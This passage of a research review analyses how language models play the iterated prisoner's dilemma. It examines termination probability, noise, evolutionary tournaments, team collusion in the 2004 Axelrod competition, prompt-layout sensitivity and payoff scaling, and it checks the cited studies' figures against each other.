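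A fixed match length has a different effect when the players don't know it, as a correction in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) illustrates. The first version described matches of 7 to 15 rounds with an upper limit that the players knew, for which theory predicts defection throughout. In fact, every match lasted 15 rounds and the prompt gave only the current round number. The models, which could also send each other messages, cooperated in 89% to 95% of moves right up to round 15. Under the original description, this would have looked like a failure of backward reasoning, but it is a reasonable way to play when the players don't know when the match will end.

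### Whether models respond to the number

Of the 12 language models in *Do LLMs Possess Strategic Intelligence?*, only GPT-5-mini adjusted to the length of the match. To examine this adjustment more closely, Pal and colleagues added a sentence to their prompt that gave a termination probability of 1%, 10%, 20% or 50%, and again asked each model what it would do after each outcome.

| Model | What changed as the termination probability rose |
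|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Nothing: Forgiver every time |
| Llama 3.3 | Nothing: grim trigger every time |
| GPT-4o | No steady trend: between grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Less cooperation in the first round and after mutual cooperation |
| GPT-5 | Less cooperation after exploiting the opponent and after mutual defection |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 adjusted in the direction theory predicts, but it is doubtful that this made them play better. Pal and colleagues found that neither model's strategy was an equilibrium against its own copy at any of these probabilities, so an opponent could always do better by playing differently. Llama 3.3 ignored the probability, but its strategy was an equilibrium at all four because grim trigger remains one up to a 50% chance of ending. The test did not include higher probabilities, where Llama's habit would have put it at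 a disadvantage.

Claude's insensitivity to the termination probability is a weakness in theory. In matches with a 50% termination probability, a player who always defects against Forgiver earns 3.67 points per round, more than the 3 from cooperating. Claude's strategy still won most of the tournaments that Pal and colleagues calculated, because the other four models rarely defected first and so rarely exploited this weakness.

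The thresholds depend on the payoffs as well as on the length. Tewolde and colleagues gave their players an 80% chance of another round. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, grim trigger and tit-for-tat need only a 50% chance to sustain cooperation. The strong cooperation that selection produced in their tournament is therefore little evidence of what would happen in shorter matches.

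*Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) has the widest comparison of match lengths, but for a different game. Models played a repeated trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest with another who can share the returns or keep them, at six average lengths from about 3 to 20 rounds. Most models earned the most per round at an average of about 13 rounds, where cooperation was also close to its highest. Longer matches helped some models and hurt others, and the ranking of the models changed noticeably with length. A tournament ranking from one termination probability may therefore not hold at another, even with the same models, prompt and payoffs.

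## Mistaken moves

Retaliation has more time to work in a long match, but mistaken moves are also more likely to occur. In their noisy tournaments, Willis and colleagues gave every move a 10% chance of turning into its opposite. With two players, at least one move is mistaken in 19% of rounds.

### What one accident does to two reciprocators

If one of two cooperating tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they then take turns exploiting each other, as tit-for-tat and suspicious tit-for-tat do, until there is another accident. If that accident turns an intended defection into cooperation, both return to cooperating. If it turns an intended cooperation into defection, both defect until the next accident.

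In the long run the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in each of the four possible outcomes, so each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) ÷ 4 = 2.25 points per round. Two players who moved at random would earn the same. Two players who always try to cooperate suffer just as many accidents but average

0.81 × 3 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.09 × 5 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.89

The accidents themselves therefore cost 0.11 points per round, and tit-for-tat's retaliation costs another 0.64.

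Making mistakes less frequent delays the decline in cooperation but does not prevent it. If each move has probability ε of being a mistake, a tit-for-tat player facing its copy cooperates in round n with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ⁿ. This probability falls to 55% by round 10 when ε is 10%, and to 57% by round 100 when ε is 1%.

### Generosity and contrition

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared three remedies: generous tit-for-tat, contrite tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift. After defecting by mistake, contrite tit-for-tat accepts the other player's retaliation and keeps cooperating.

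A remedy has to restore cooperation between copies without rewarding deliberate defectors. These are the long-run payoffs per round at 10% noise, worked out from each strategy's rules:

| Strategy | Against its own copy | What always defect earns against it |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2.89 | 4.41 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.81 | 1.64 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving a third of defections | 2.74 | 2.54 |
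| Forgiver | 2.65 | 2.94 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.60 | 2.85 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving a tenth | 2.52 | 1.88 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1.60 |
| Grim trigger | 1.29 | 1.29 |

A lone defector can invade a large population of copies of a strategy if the defector scores higher against the copies than they score against each other. This happens with win-stay, lose-shift, which Wu and Axelrod also found not to be robust.

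They found that generosity is highly effective when the other players have not adapted to noise, and that contrition is even more effective when they have. Contrition corrects only a player's own mistakes. If the opponent defects by mistake, contrite tit-for-tat retaliates, and the two return to cooperation quickly only if the opponent is also contrite.

### How language models respond to a slip

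Pal and colleagues did not run noisy matches, but the cooperation rates they measured can be used to work out what would happen if one of two cooperating copies of a model defected by accident. The table shows the results, assuming that there are no further mistakes and that each move depends only on the previous round.

| Model | Average time until both cooperate again |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | About 3 rounds |
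| Llama 3.3 | About 4 rounds |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 10 rounds |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Never: the copies take turns exploiting each other |
| GPT-4o | Never: both defect for good |

At 10% noise, the next accident would usually come before two Gemini copies had recovered from the last one.

A model may be more forgiving if its prompt mentions mistakes. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 play ten rounds against a player that defected once, in the first round, and cooperated from then on. GPT-4 never cooperated again. Changing the labels, the order of the options or the currency of the payoffs made no difference. When the researchers told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 resumed cooperating in round 3.

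When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that the opponent would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in every round, which earns the most points against such an opponent. Its earlier refusal to cooperate therefore did not come from a failure to detect the pattern.

Payne and Alloui-Cros describe their tournament with a permanent random player as a noisy environment. In that tournament, GPT-4o mini cooperated after 23.4% of the rounds in which an opponent exploited it, up from 15.5% in the ordinary tournament. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so after 11.0%, up from 3.4%. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that Gemini learned to forgive the random player's defections. However, forgiving a random player gains nothing, because its next move doesn't depend on what the other player does. Forgiveness helps when the opponent meant to cooperate and will respond to being forgiven.

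### The models' programs under noise

The table gives the average payoff per round when cooperative programs by the same model played each other with 10% noise. The noiseless figure is in brackets.

| Model | Default | Refine | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.62 (3.00) | 2.61 (2.99) | 2.74 (2.82) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.07 (2.99) | 2.05 (2.86) | 2.51 (2.64) |

GPT-4o's programs did about as well as moderately generous versions of tit-for-tat. Claude's Default and Refine programs did worse than plain tit-for-tat, and therefore worse than players moving at random. Some of them must have punished accidents more harshly than tit-for-tat does. This may be partly because Claude's programs tend to compare running scores, and a single accident by the opponent leaves a program 5 points behind.

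Willis and colleagues infer from Claude's average score of 2.07 that about half of all rounds ended in mutual defection. That is slightly too high. Even when both players intend the same move, noise makes their moves differ in 18% of rounds, so mutual defection can account for at most 42% of rounds.

The researchers think the Prose style helped Claude because Claude understands accidental hostility better in a real-world scenario. The style also made Claude's three dispositions much harder to tell apart. In the Prose style, its aggressive programs earned 2.19 from one another, more than its cooperative programs did in the Default style.

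### Evolution from a balanced start

Willis and colleagues and Zúñiga Bolívar also repeated their balanced-start Moran runs with noise. Each cell gives the percentages of runs that ended all-aggressive, all-cooperative and all-neutral.

| Model | Default | Refine | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 / 42 / 42 | 28 / 38 / 34 | 23 / 41 / 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 / 37 / 48 | 37 / 34 / 29 | 17 / 33 / 50 |
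| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24 / 40 / 36 | 29 / 41 / 30 | 28 / 37 / 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20 / 39 / 41 | 36 / 32 / 32 | 40 / 28 / 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31 / 35 / 34 | 32 / 37 / 31 | 36 / 29 / 34 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 14 / 47 / 39 | 25 / 42 / 33 | 31 / 34 / 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42 / 29 / 30 | 38 / 32 / 30 | 40 / 23 / 37 |
| Qwen3-Max | 44 / 28 / 28 | 29 / 36 / 35 | 31 / 33 / 37 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 28 / 35 / 37 | 25 / 40 / 34 | 31 / 33 / 36 |
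| GLM-5.1 | 35 / 35 / 30 | 35 / 32 / 33 | 41 / 30 / 29 |

Noise raised the all-aggressive share in all 30 combinations of model and style, including the 12 in Zúñiga Bolívar's Western study. The aggressive disposition never reached its 33% baseline without noise. With noise, it finished above the baseline in 11 combinations, but by about three standard errors or more in only five. Four of those five come from the Chinese study, and the other is Gemini 2.5 Flash in the Prose style.

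Zúñiga Bolívar measures a model's sensitivity to noise by how much its share of all-cooperative outcomes falls, averaged over the three prompt styles. That measure leaves out the neutral programs, which mostly play like the cooperative ones, so the table also gives the average rise in all-aggressive outcomes.

| Model | Fall in all-cooperative outcomes (points) | Rise in all-aggressive outcomes (points) |
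|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 15 | 17 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10 | 17 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 20 |
| Qwen3-Max | 12 | 26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14 | 27 |

By the first measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks much more robust than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zúñiga Bolívar had predicted this improvement but doesn't consider it confirmed. The figure for the older model comes from only 100 runs per setting, and a fall is the difference between two uncertain shares. He puts the standard error of the 7-point gap between the models at about 7.8 points, so chance would produce a gap that large about four times in ten. He chose not to rerun the older model with 500 runs, because adding an experiment to settle this one question would have let the results influence the design.

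The second measure gives a stronger reason for doubt because it reverses the ranking. Aggressive takeovers rose by 17 points for the newer Claude and 12 for the older one. Most of the newer model's losses from noise were among its neutral programs, which the first measure leaves out.

### Does noise hide aggression?

Willis and colleagues suggest that noise helps aggressive agents by masking their aggression. An opponent who breaks a run of mutual cooperation must be trying to exploit you if there is no noise, but may have defected by accident if there is. That possibility weakens the case for retaliating and lets a restrained aggressor get away with more. Au and Nau (2006) had already examined the same uncertainty in *Is it Accidental or Intentional*, a chapter on the noisy game.

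A simpler explanation is that cooperators lead because of the points they earn from each other, and noise reduces those points even if aggressors get no better at exploiting anyone.

As a test, the table below applies the takeover formula from the balanced-start tournaments to the published payoffs. Each figure is the calculated chance that the aggressive disposition takes over. The second column uses the noisy values only for what cooperative and neutral agents earn from each other, and the third uses them only for matches that involve an aggressive agent.

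| Model and style | No noise | Noise only among non-aggressive agents | Noise only in matches with aggressive agents | Noise in all matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Default | 21% | 31% | 12% | 20% |
| GPT-4o, Refine | 19% | 26% | 19% | 26% |
| GPT-4o, Prose | 12% | 15% | 22% | 26% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Default | 5% | 15% | 5% | 14% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Refine | 16% | 28% | 17% | 30% |
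| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Prose | 15% | 18% | 27% | 31% |

The last column matches the simulations within the chance variation expected from 100 runs, except for Claude's Prose programs, where the simulation gave only 17%.

In the Default and Refine styles, the simpler explanation accounts for the whole increase. For GPT-4o's Default programs, noise reduced the aggressors' lead over neutral opponents in their own matches from 0.71 to 0.47 points per round, the opposite of what masking predicts.

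In the Prose style, most of the increase comes from matches with aggressive agents. GPT-4o's results there fit the masking explanation, since the aggressive programs' lead over cooperative ones grew from 0.21 to 0.44 points per round. Claude's results don't fit it, because its aggressive programs and their cooperative opponents both earned more, and the lead stayed at about 0.2. Noise can also interrupt mutual defection. Two suspicious tit-for-tat players earn 1 point per round without noise and 2.25 with it, because they copy accidental cooperation as well as defection.

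Masking may matter more for some newer models. Zúñiga Bolívar had models write separate programs for noisy matches, so a model could make its cooperative programs more forgiving in advance. With noise, all-aggressive outcomes for Qwen3-Max's Default set rose from 1% to 44%. If its aggressive programs still always defected and the others played plain tit-for-tat, the formula would give only 17%. If the others forgave a third of defections, it would give 46%, because programs written to forgive accidents would also forgive deliberate defections. This is a guess about what Qwen wrote, but he has released the programs, so it can be checked.

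## Who else is in the tournament

Noise made aggressive takeovers more common in populations that started balanced. Both Willis and colleagues and Zúñiga Bolívar also started populations with eight aggressive agents, two cooperative and two neutral. Without selection, the chance of an aggressive takeover is 67% from that start, compared with 33% from a balanced one.

### When aggressive agents start in the majority

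GPT-4o's Default programs ended all-aggressive in 14% of runs from the balanced start and in 66% from the aggressive majority, with the same programs and the same payoffs. These are the agents' totals against their 11 opponents at the start of the second kind of run:

- Aggressive: 7 × 1.81 + 2 × 2.09 + 2 × 2.26 = 21.37
- Cooperative: 8 × 1.55 + 1 × 3.00 + 2 × 2.99 = 21.38
- Neutral: 8 × 1.55 + 2 × 2.99 + 1 × 2.99 = 21.37

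Selection has nothing to act on at first, and the 66% matches the baseline. (The published shares for this setting add up to 102%, which 100 runs can't produce, so at least one of them is a misprint.)

The tie lasts only until the first change in the population. With seven aggressive agents, the others earn about 5% more than the aggressive ones, and with nine, about 5% less, so whichever side gains first has a small advantage. Aggressive agents lose more by being rare than they gain by being common, so the takeover formula gives them a 61% chance from this start, too close to 67% for 100 runs to tell the two apart. Willis and colleagues expected aggressive agents to have an advantage if they started with an even larger majority. By the formula, their chance of takeover exceeds their starting share only if they start with 11 of the 12 places, and then by less than a percentage point.

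The table gives the percentage of runs that ended all-aggressive from the aggressive majority, first without noise and then with it.

| Model | Default | Refine | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66 / 59 | 49 / 63 | 35 / 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36 / 41 | 50 / 60 | 41 / 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 / 60 | 59 / 62 | 32 / 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 / 61 | 56 / 73 | 65 / 77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 / 63 | 62 / 66 | 60 / 70 |
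| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22 / 52 | 28 / 60 | 46 / 66 |

Without noise, all 12 combinations in Zúñiga Bolívar's study of May 2026 ended below the baseline, from 12% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 Default to 65% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Prose. The difference comes largely from how agents score against aggressors. Claude's aggressive programs earn 1.00 per round from each other, while its cooperative programs earn 1.89 from them. A cooperative agent therefore totals 24.1 at the start and an aggressive one 14.5, so cooperative agents do better even when they are outnumbered. Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperative Prose programs earn only 0.99 from aggressors, who earn 1.29 from each other, so an aggressive agent totals 15.7 at the start and a cooperative one 14.6.

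With noise, the 12 combinations ended all-aggressive in 52% to 77% of runs. Zúñiga Bolívar writes that two exceeded the baseline, but his table shows three, at 70%, 73% and 77%. The one at 70% could have exceeded it by chance.

Averaged over the four models and three styles, all-aggressive outcomes rose with noise from 13% to 29% when the population started balanced, and from 42% to 65% when it started with an aggressive majority. In noisy matches, aggressive agents took over almost as often as one would expect from their starting numbers alone.

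### A random player that keeps coming back

In a tournament with a 10% termination probability, Payne and Alloui-Cros put a random player back into the field in every phase. The Bayesian player and generous tit-for-tat finished with four copies each, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gradual and win-stay-lose-shift finished with three each. GPT-4o mini, tit-for-tat and grim trigger kept their two copies each. Alternator, Prober and suspicious tit-for-tat died out.

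Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that Gemini copes better than GPT-4o mini with unpredictable opponents, because it finished behind GPT-4o mini in the ordinary tournament but ahead of it in this one. They say Gemini ended with four copies, twice as many as GPT-4o mini, but their population table lists three for Gemini.

The field was hardly more unpredictable than usual, though. These are the numbers of random players in each phase:

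| Tournament | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 4 | Phase 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Random player put back | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both rows add up to six. The models met random players about equally often in the two tournaments, so extra randomness can't explain why both models forgave more in the second. The comparison is more useful as a rough measure of how much two runs can differ under nearly the same conditions. The Bayesian player finished with seven copies in one tournament and four in the other, and the two language models swapped places.

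### A field of language models

In the all-model tournament by Payne and Alloui-Cros, the population developed as follows:

| Phase | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Bayesian | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Payne and Alloui-Cros explain GPT-4o mini's decline by its good nature, which more ruthless opponents exploited. Yet Claude 3 Haiku forgave more and gained a copy. Under the squared-score formula, a model falls from five copies to three only if it scores at least 16% below the average. That is hard to believe in a field this cooperative, where the random player's poor score lowers the average. More likely, the low average earned an extra copy for three of the four kinds besides the random player, making 5 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 23 agents. The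 step that trims the population back to 20 would then remove three copies of the lowest scorer that still had any. If that was GPT-4o mini, it would drop from six copies to three. The populations in phases 2 and 3 were identical, so luck in the matches decided when this happened.

Gemini cooperated in 92.5% of its moves, GPT-4o mini in 95.7% and Claude in 95.8%. In the ordinary tournament with the same termination probability, Gemini had cooperated in 85.2% and GPT-4o mini in 87.6%. Payne and Alloui-Cros think Gemini cooperates more once it realises that its opponents are "not simple automatons".

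The prompt, as described, showed Gemini the moves of the current match but not who the opponent was, so Gemini had little to recognise its opponents by. As long as both sides cooperate, a match against tit-for-tat produces the same record as a match against Claude.

A simpler explanation is that the all-model tournament had few defectors. Eight of the 24 agents that started the ordinary tournament defect, or may defect, in the first two rounds whatever the opponent does: Alternator, Prober, suspicious tit-for-tat and the random player. In the all-model tournament, the only such players were the four random ones, and three of those were gone after the first phase.

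Gemini's strategic fingerprints allow a rough check. It cooperated after 99.2% of rounds of mutual cooperation in both tournaments, so it was no nicer to already cooperative opponents in the all-model tournament than in the ordinary one. If opening moves are counted as following mutual cooperation, its overall cooperation rates imply that about 85% of its moves did so in the ordinary tournament and about 92% in the all-model one. If Gemini had kept its ordinary fingerprint but faced the all-model mix of situations, it would have cooperated in 92% or 93% of its moves, which matches its actual rate.

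The check is less conclusive for GPT-4o mini, which became much more willing to forgive an exploiter and may have restored cooperation more often as a result. Running Gemini against a field of tit-for-tat programs would be a direct test. If it cooperated as often there, its cooperation could be explained without assuming that it recognised its opponents.

### Which classic strategies to invite

Replacing one opponent in the hand-worked tournament at the start of this report moved always defect from first place to last. Rankings in larger tournaments are less sensitive to a single replacement, but they still depend on which strategies take part.

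*Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) gives reference scores for 18 strategies that earlier researchers had also used as a test field. With noise added, tit-for-tat fell from fourth to sixth and always defect rose from fifteenth to fifth. Six of the 18 never react to their opponent: always cooperate, always defect, the random player and three that repeat a fixed pattern. Such a field suits strategies that quickly stop cooperating with an opponent, such as grim trigger, which came third with and without noise.

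Win-stay, lose-shift had the most copies at the end of Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament with the older models. But in *Top Score in Axelrod Tournament* (2021), Vincent and Fryer found that it ranked only around 100th among some 220 strategies from the Axelrod library. Tit-for-tat came third in a 2012 tournament, according to *A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2020).

Optimised programs take the library's top places, often after training against its own strategies. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained several strategies against more than 170 opponents, and all of them won standard tournaments against those same opponents. Vincent and Fryer wrote a strategy by hand that came about 35th. After 500 generations of evolution, its descendant came first by about 0.01 points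 per round. Coming first therefore depends partly on how well a strategy fits one list of opponents. Researchers who rank a language model against classic strategies haven't trained it on those opponents, but they still choose them, and their lists range from two strategies to 240.

### The 2004 competition

Organisers also decide how many entries one participant may submit. A 2004 competition marking the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's work invited researchers to enter more than one player. Rogers and colleagues at the University of Southampton entered four teams of 28 players, 112 of the 223 entries.

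Each team had one leader, and the other 27 existed to help it win. A match went like this:

1. Every team player opened with a fixed sequence of cooperations and defections that served as a password.
2. If an ordinary member recognised its leader, it cooperated for the rest of the match while the leader defected, which gave the leader 5 points per round and the member 0.
3. Two ordinary members that recognised each other cooperated.
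4. Against anyone else, ordinary members defected throughout. The winning leader played tit-for-tat.

Mistaken moves can garble the password. At 10% noise, two players who each open with seven fixed moves make all 14 correctly only 23% of the time. The team therefore used an error-correcting code, which lets a player identify the intended sequence even if one of the seven moves is wrong. This raised the chance of mutual recognition to 72%.

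Slany and Kienreich, who entered rival strategies, reproduce the top scores from the league without noise in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Southampton's entries took the first three places, the winner with 117,057 points, and grim trigger came fourth with 100,611. If matches averaged 200 rounds and only the winner's 27 teammates helped it, they gave it up to 27,000 points. Had they defected against it as they did against outsiders, it would have scored about 95,000, behind grim trigger.

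The winner played tit-for-tat against everyone outside its team, though the university's announcement of the win, *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* (Lewis, 2004), quotes team member Nick Jennings as saying that the solution beat tit-for-tat.

The teams probably changed the ranking of the other entrants too. Slany and Kienreich attribute grim trigger's high place to the many Southampton members that always defected against outsiders. Grim trigger wastes only one round on such an opponent, whereas their own entry, a more forgiving tit-for-tat, kept trying to restore cooperation. They had also submitted a leader with more than 10,000 clones, but the organisers admitted only one clone. They estimate that 100 more would have been enough to win.

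Such teams can be small. When Rogers and colleagues added a leader and two members with a longer password to their 18 test strategies at 10% noise, one of the three won 86% of the tournaments. The same team still won 77% of the time when high scorers multiplied from one generation to the next. Members gained more by cooperating reliably with each other, which most strategies fail to do in noisy matches, than they lost to their leader. In matches without noise, selection over generations does weaken teams whose members sacrifice themselves.

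The 2005 competition limited each institution to 20 players and added a league with one entry per team. Even in that league, Slany and Kienreich found two weak strategies that gave in when the winner or their own entry defected, but not when tit-for-tat did. They first suspected collusion but later decided it was probably a coincidence.

### One model's programs playing each other

Language-model tournaments have no rule against shared authorship, and in most studies where models write programs, a single model writes every program in a population. This was the case in the 2025 experiment by Willis and colleagues and in both of Zúñiga Bolívar's studies. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner likewise used only Kimi K2 agents in their evolving population. The main exception is the study of 512 simulated users, who choose among three models.

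An aggressive program's success in these populations depends on how other programs written by the same model respond to aggression. GPT-4o's aggressive programs earned 2.26 points per round against GPT-4o's neutral programs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's earned only 1.44 against Claude's neutral programs. GPT-4o's aggressive programs might do worse against Claude's programs, and Claude's might do better against GPT-4o's. The published payoffs are not enough to determine this because they cover only matches between programs written by the same model.

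This limits Zúñiga Bolívar's advice that the choice of provider strongly predicts how a system of agents will develop. His evidence comes from systems in which every agent uses the same model, and he lists populations that mix providers as an open question. Answering it would take little work, because he and Willis and colleagues have published their programs.

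## Prompt wording, payoff size and the number of runs

A new set of opponents is a different test, so it may well produce a different ranking. The ranking should not depend on changes such as printing the same instructions as a list instead of a paragraph, or running the same tournament again.

### One persona in three layouts

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had two copies of a model play each other for 10 rounds with Axelrod's payoffs, and the prompt stated the number of rounds. Each copy received a persona with instructions to maximise its long-term payoff, look for exploitable patterns in the opponent's play and stay competitive. The researchers wrote this persona as prose, as a bulleted list and as a table, and ran 30 matches with each. In separate tests, they described the game in standard, moral or risk terms, and showed the earlier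 moves as a table or as a narrative, with or without summary statistics.

The table gives the change in cooperation in percentage points. An asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant.

| Model | Persona as list instead of prose | Persona as table instead of prose | Largest gap between game descriptions | Largest gap between history formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2* | 19.3 | 6.2 |
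| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 | 3.3 | 2.7* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 | 9.0* | 13.8* |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0* |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with the prose persona and in 23.0% with the list. Its average payoff was 1.48 points per round lower with the list, and Claude's was 1.49 lower. Two copies of a model always average between 1 and 3 points per round, so both drops were about three quarters of the possible range.

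The prose persona also differs slightly in wording from the list and the table, which share nearly all their phrases. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 97.0% of rounds when given the table, so the list's effect on it must come mostly from the layout. Gemini lost about 36 points with either the list or the table, so its drop could come from their shared wording, which makes staying "strategic and competitive" a separate instruction.

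Ye and colleagues did not set out to rank the models, but shifts this large can rearrange a ranking. Replacing prose with a list changes the gap in cooperation between GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek by 74 percentage points. DeepSeek probably cooperated almost all the time with both formats, because its payoff fell by only 0.01 points, about the drop expected from a few isolated defections between steady cooperators. If so, the two models look equally cooperative with the prose persona, and DeepSeek looks about four times as cooperative with the list. Even if Claude cooperated in every round with prose, it cooperated in at most 86% of rounds with the table, at least 11 percentage points less than GPT-5.2. With the list, Claude and GPT-5.2 each cooperated in less than a quarter of rounds. These figures don't prove that any two models swapped places, but they show large gaps opening and closing. By comparison,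 only 0.01 points per round separated GPT-4o mini from Gemini 2.5 Flash in Payne and Alloui-Cros's ordinary tournament.

### The same persona against other opponents

In May, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) reported an earlier version of these experiments in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. Against an opponent that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 more points per round with the table persona than with the prose one. Cooperating with such an opponent earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so 2.00 is the largest possible gap. The model must therefore have cooperated in every round with the prose persona and defected in every round with the table. With the list, it earned about 3.54 points per round, so it defected in roughly a quarter of rounds.

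The table therefore led GPT-5.2 to exploit an unconditional cooperator heavily and to cooperate almost perfectly with its own copy. A researcher who compared prose with a table only in matches between copies would wrongly conclude that the layout doesn't matter.

Ye and colleagues attribute such differences to interaction, in which one player's changed move alters the other's next one. Some of the difference may also come from how the prompt described the opponent. It described a fixed strategy as following an unknown policy, but a copy as another model with the same prompt, which gives the player a good reason to expect cooperation.

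Surprisingly, GPT-5.2 also cooperated less with the standard terms in the test of game descriptions than it had in the persona test with the same prose persona. It cooperated in 98.2% of rounds in the persona test. In the test of game descriptions, its rate with the standard terms can't have been above 80.7%, because it was 19.3 points higher when the prompt called the two moves cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person. The most likely cause is that the game descriptions told the model to maximise its total points, while the basic prompt asked only for a reasonable action. Pal and colleagues found that a similar sentence made three models defect almost constantly.

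Ye and colleagues distinguish prompt changes that are relevant to a claim from those that are not. Moral language also affects people, so a model's response to it limits where a claim about cooperation applies. Bullet points have no such meaning, and Ye and colleagues classify the claim that GPT-5.2 cooperates stably as "implementation-sensitive".

### Payoffs ten times as large

Multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number should not change how a player plays. A strategy's expected total is a sum of payoffs, so every strategy's total grows by the same factor and the best one stays best. With payoffs of 50, 30, 10 and 0, for example, cooperating with grim trigger is worthwhile when

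30 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 50 + 10δ ÷ (1 − δ)

where δ is the chance of another round. This gives δ ≥ 1/2, the same threshold as with 5, 3, 1 and 0.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (January 2026) tested how payoff size and prompt language affect play by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. Players had to keep their penalties low. Each player received a penalty of 2 for mutual cooperation and 6 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the cooperator 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by 0.1, 1 or 10 and wrote the prompt in English, French, Arabic, Chinese or Vietnamese. They ran 1,800 matches of 10 rounds, and the players knew the length. A trained classifier, helped by simple rules, then matched each player's moves to always cooperate, always defect, win-stay-lose-shift or tit-for-tat.

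The always-defect strategy accounted for about 39% of the matched play at the smallest penalties and 18% at the largest. GPT-4o's share fell from 49%, about twice Mistral's, to 21%, about equal to Mistral's or slightly below it. Mistral's share stayed within a few points of 25%.

Three smaller open models, playing 30 rounds with multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000, also cooperated more as the penalties grew from the smallest values. Cooperation was highest around the original penalties and ten times those, and it stopped rising or fell at the extremes, so higher stakes did not always increase cooperation.

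In the researchers' evolutionary calculation, by contrast, always defect has a long-run share of 38% of the population at the smallest stakes and 97% at the largest. The calculation assumes Fermi imitation, under which larger payoffs make selection stronger. The share rises with the stakes because of this selection rule, since a player's best reply stays the same throughout. The researchers think the models cooperate more at high stakes because of alignment training and because people do so in the models' training texts. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test either.

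The language of the prompt had an effect of similar size, although native speakers had translated the prompts and checked them by translating back. Among the three larger models, the always-defect strategy made up 22% of play in English and 30% in Arabic, while its share ranged from 19% to 32% between models. Among the smaller models, its share ranged from 10% in Vietnamese to 34% in Arabic, a wider range than between models.

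These percentages are rough because about a quarter of the players that the classifier matched fitted more than one strategy, and the researchers counted those players once under each. For example, a player who cooperates for ten rounds with a cooperator fits three of the four strategies.

### What counts as a repetition

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament condition once, collecting almost 32,000 moves in total. The moves are useful for measuring strategic fingerprints, but not for estimating how much a final population varies by luck. Each phase starts from the population that the previous phase produced, so a strategy that gains a copy by chance in phase 1 carries that advantage into phase 2. Each condition therefore gives one observation of which strategy grows.

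The payoff-scaling study has a milder version of this problem. Its statistical tests treat the two players in a match as independent, although each responds to the other's moves, so the tests overstate the precision of the results. The researchers acknowledge this.

In the audits, the unit of analysis is a whole match. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's 75-point drop runs from 62 to 88 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 35 points across pairs of matches. A single pair could easily have shown a drop of 40 points or a total collapse. Even with 30 runs, Gemini's shift of 13.8 points between history formats was not significant, while GPT-5.2's shift of 6.2 was, because Gemini's results varied more. A non-significant result like Gemini's is therefore poor evidence that a model is stable.

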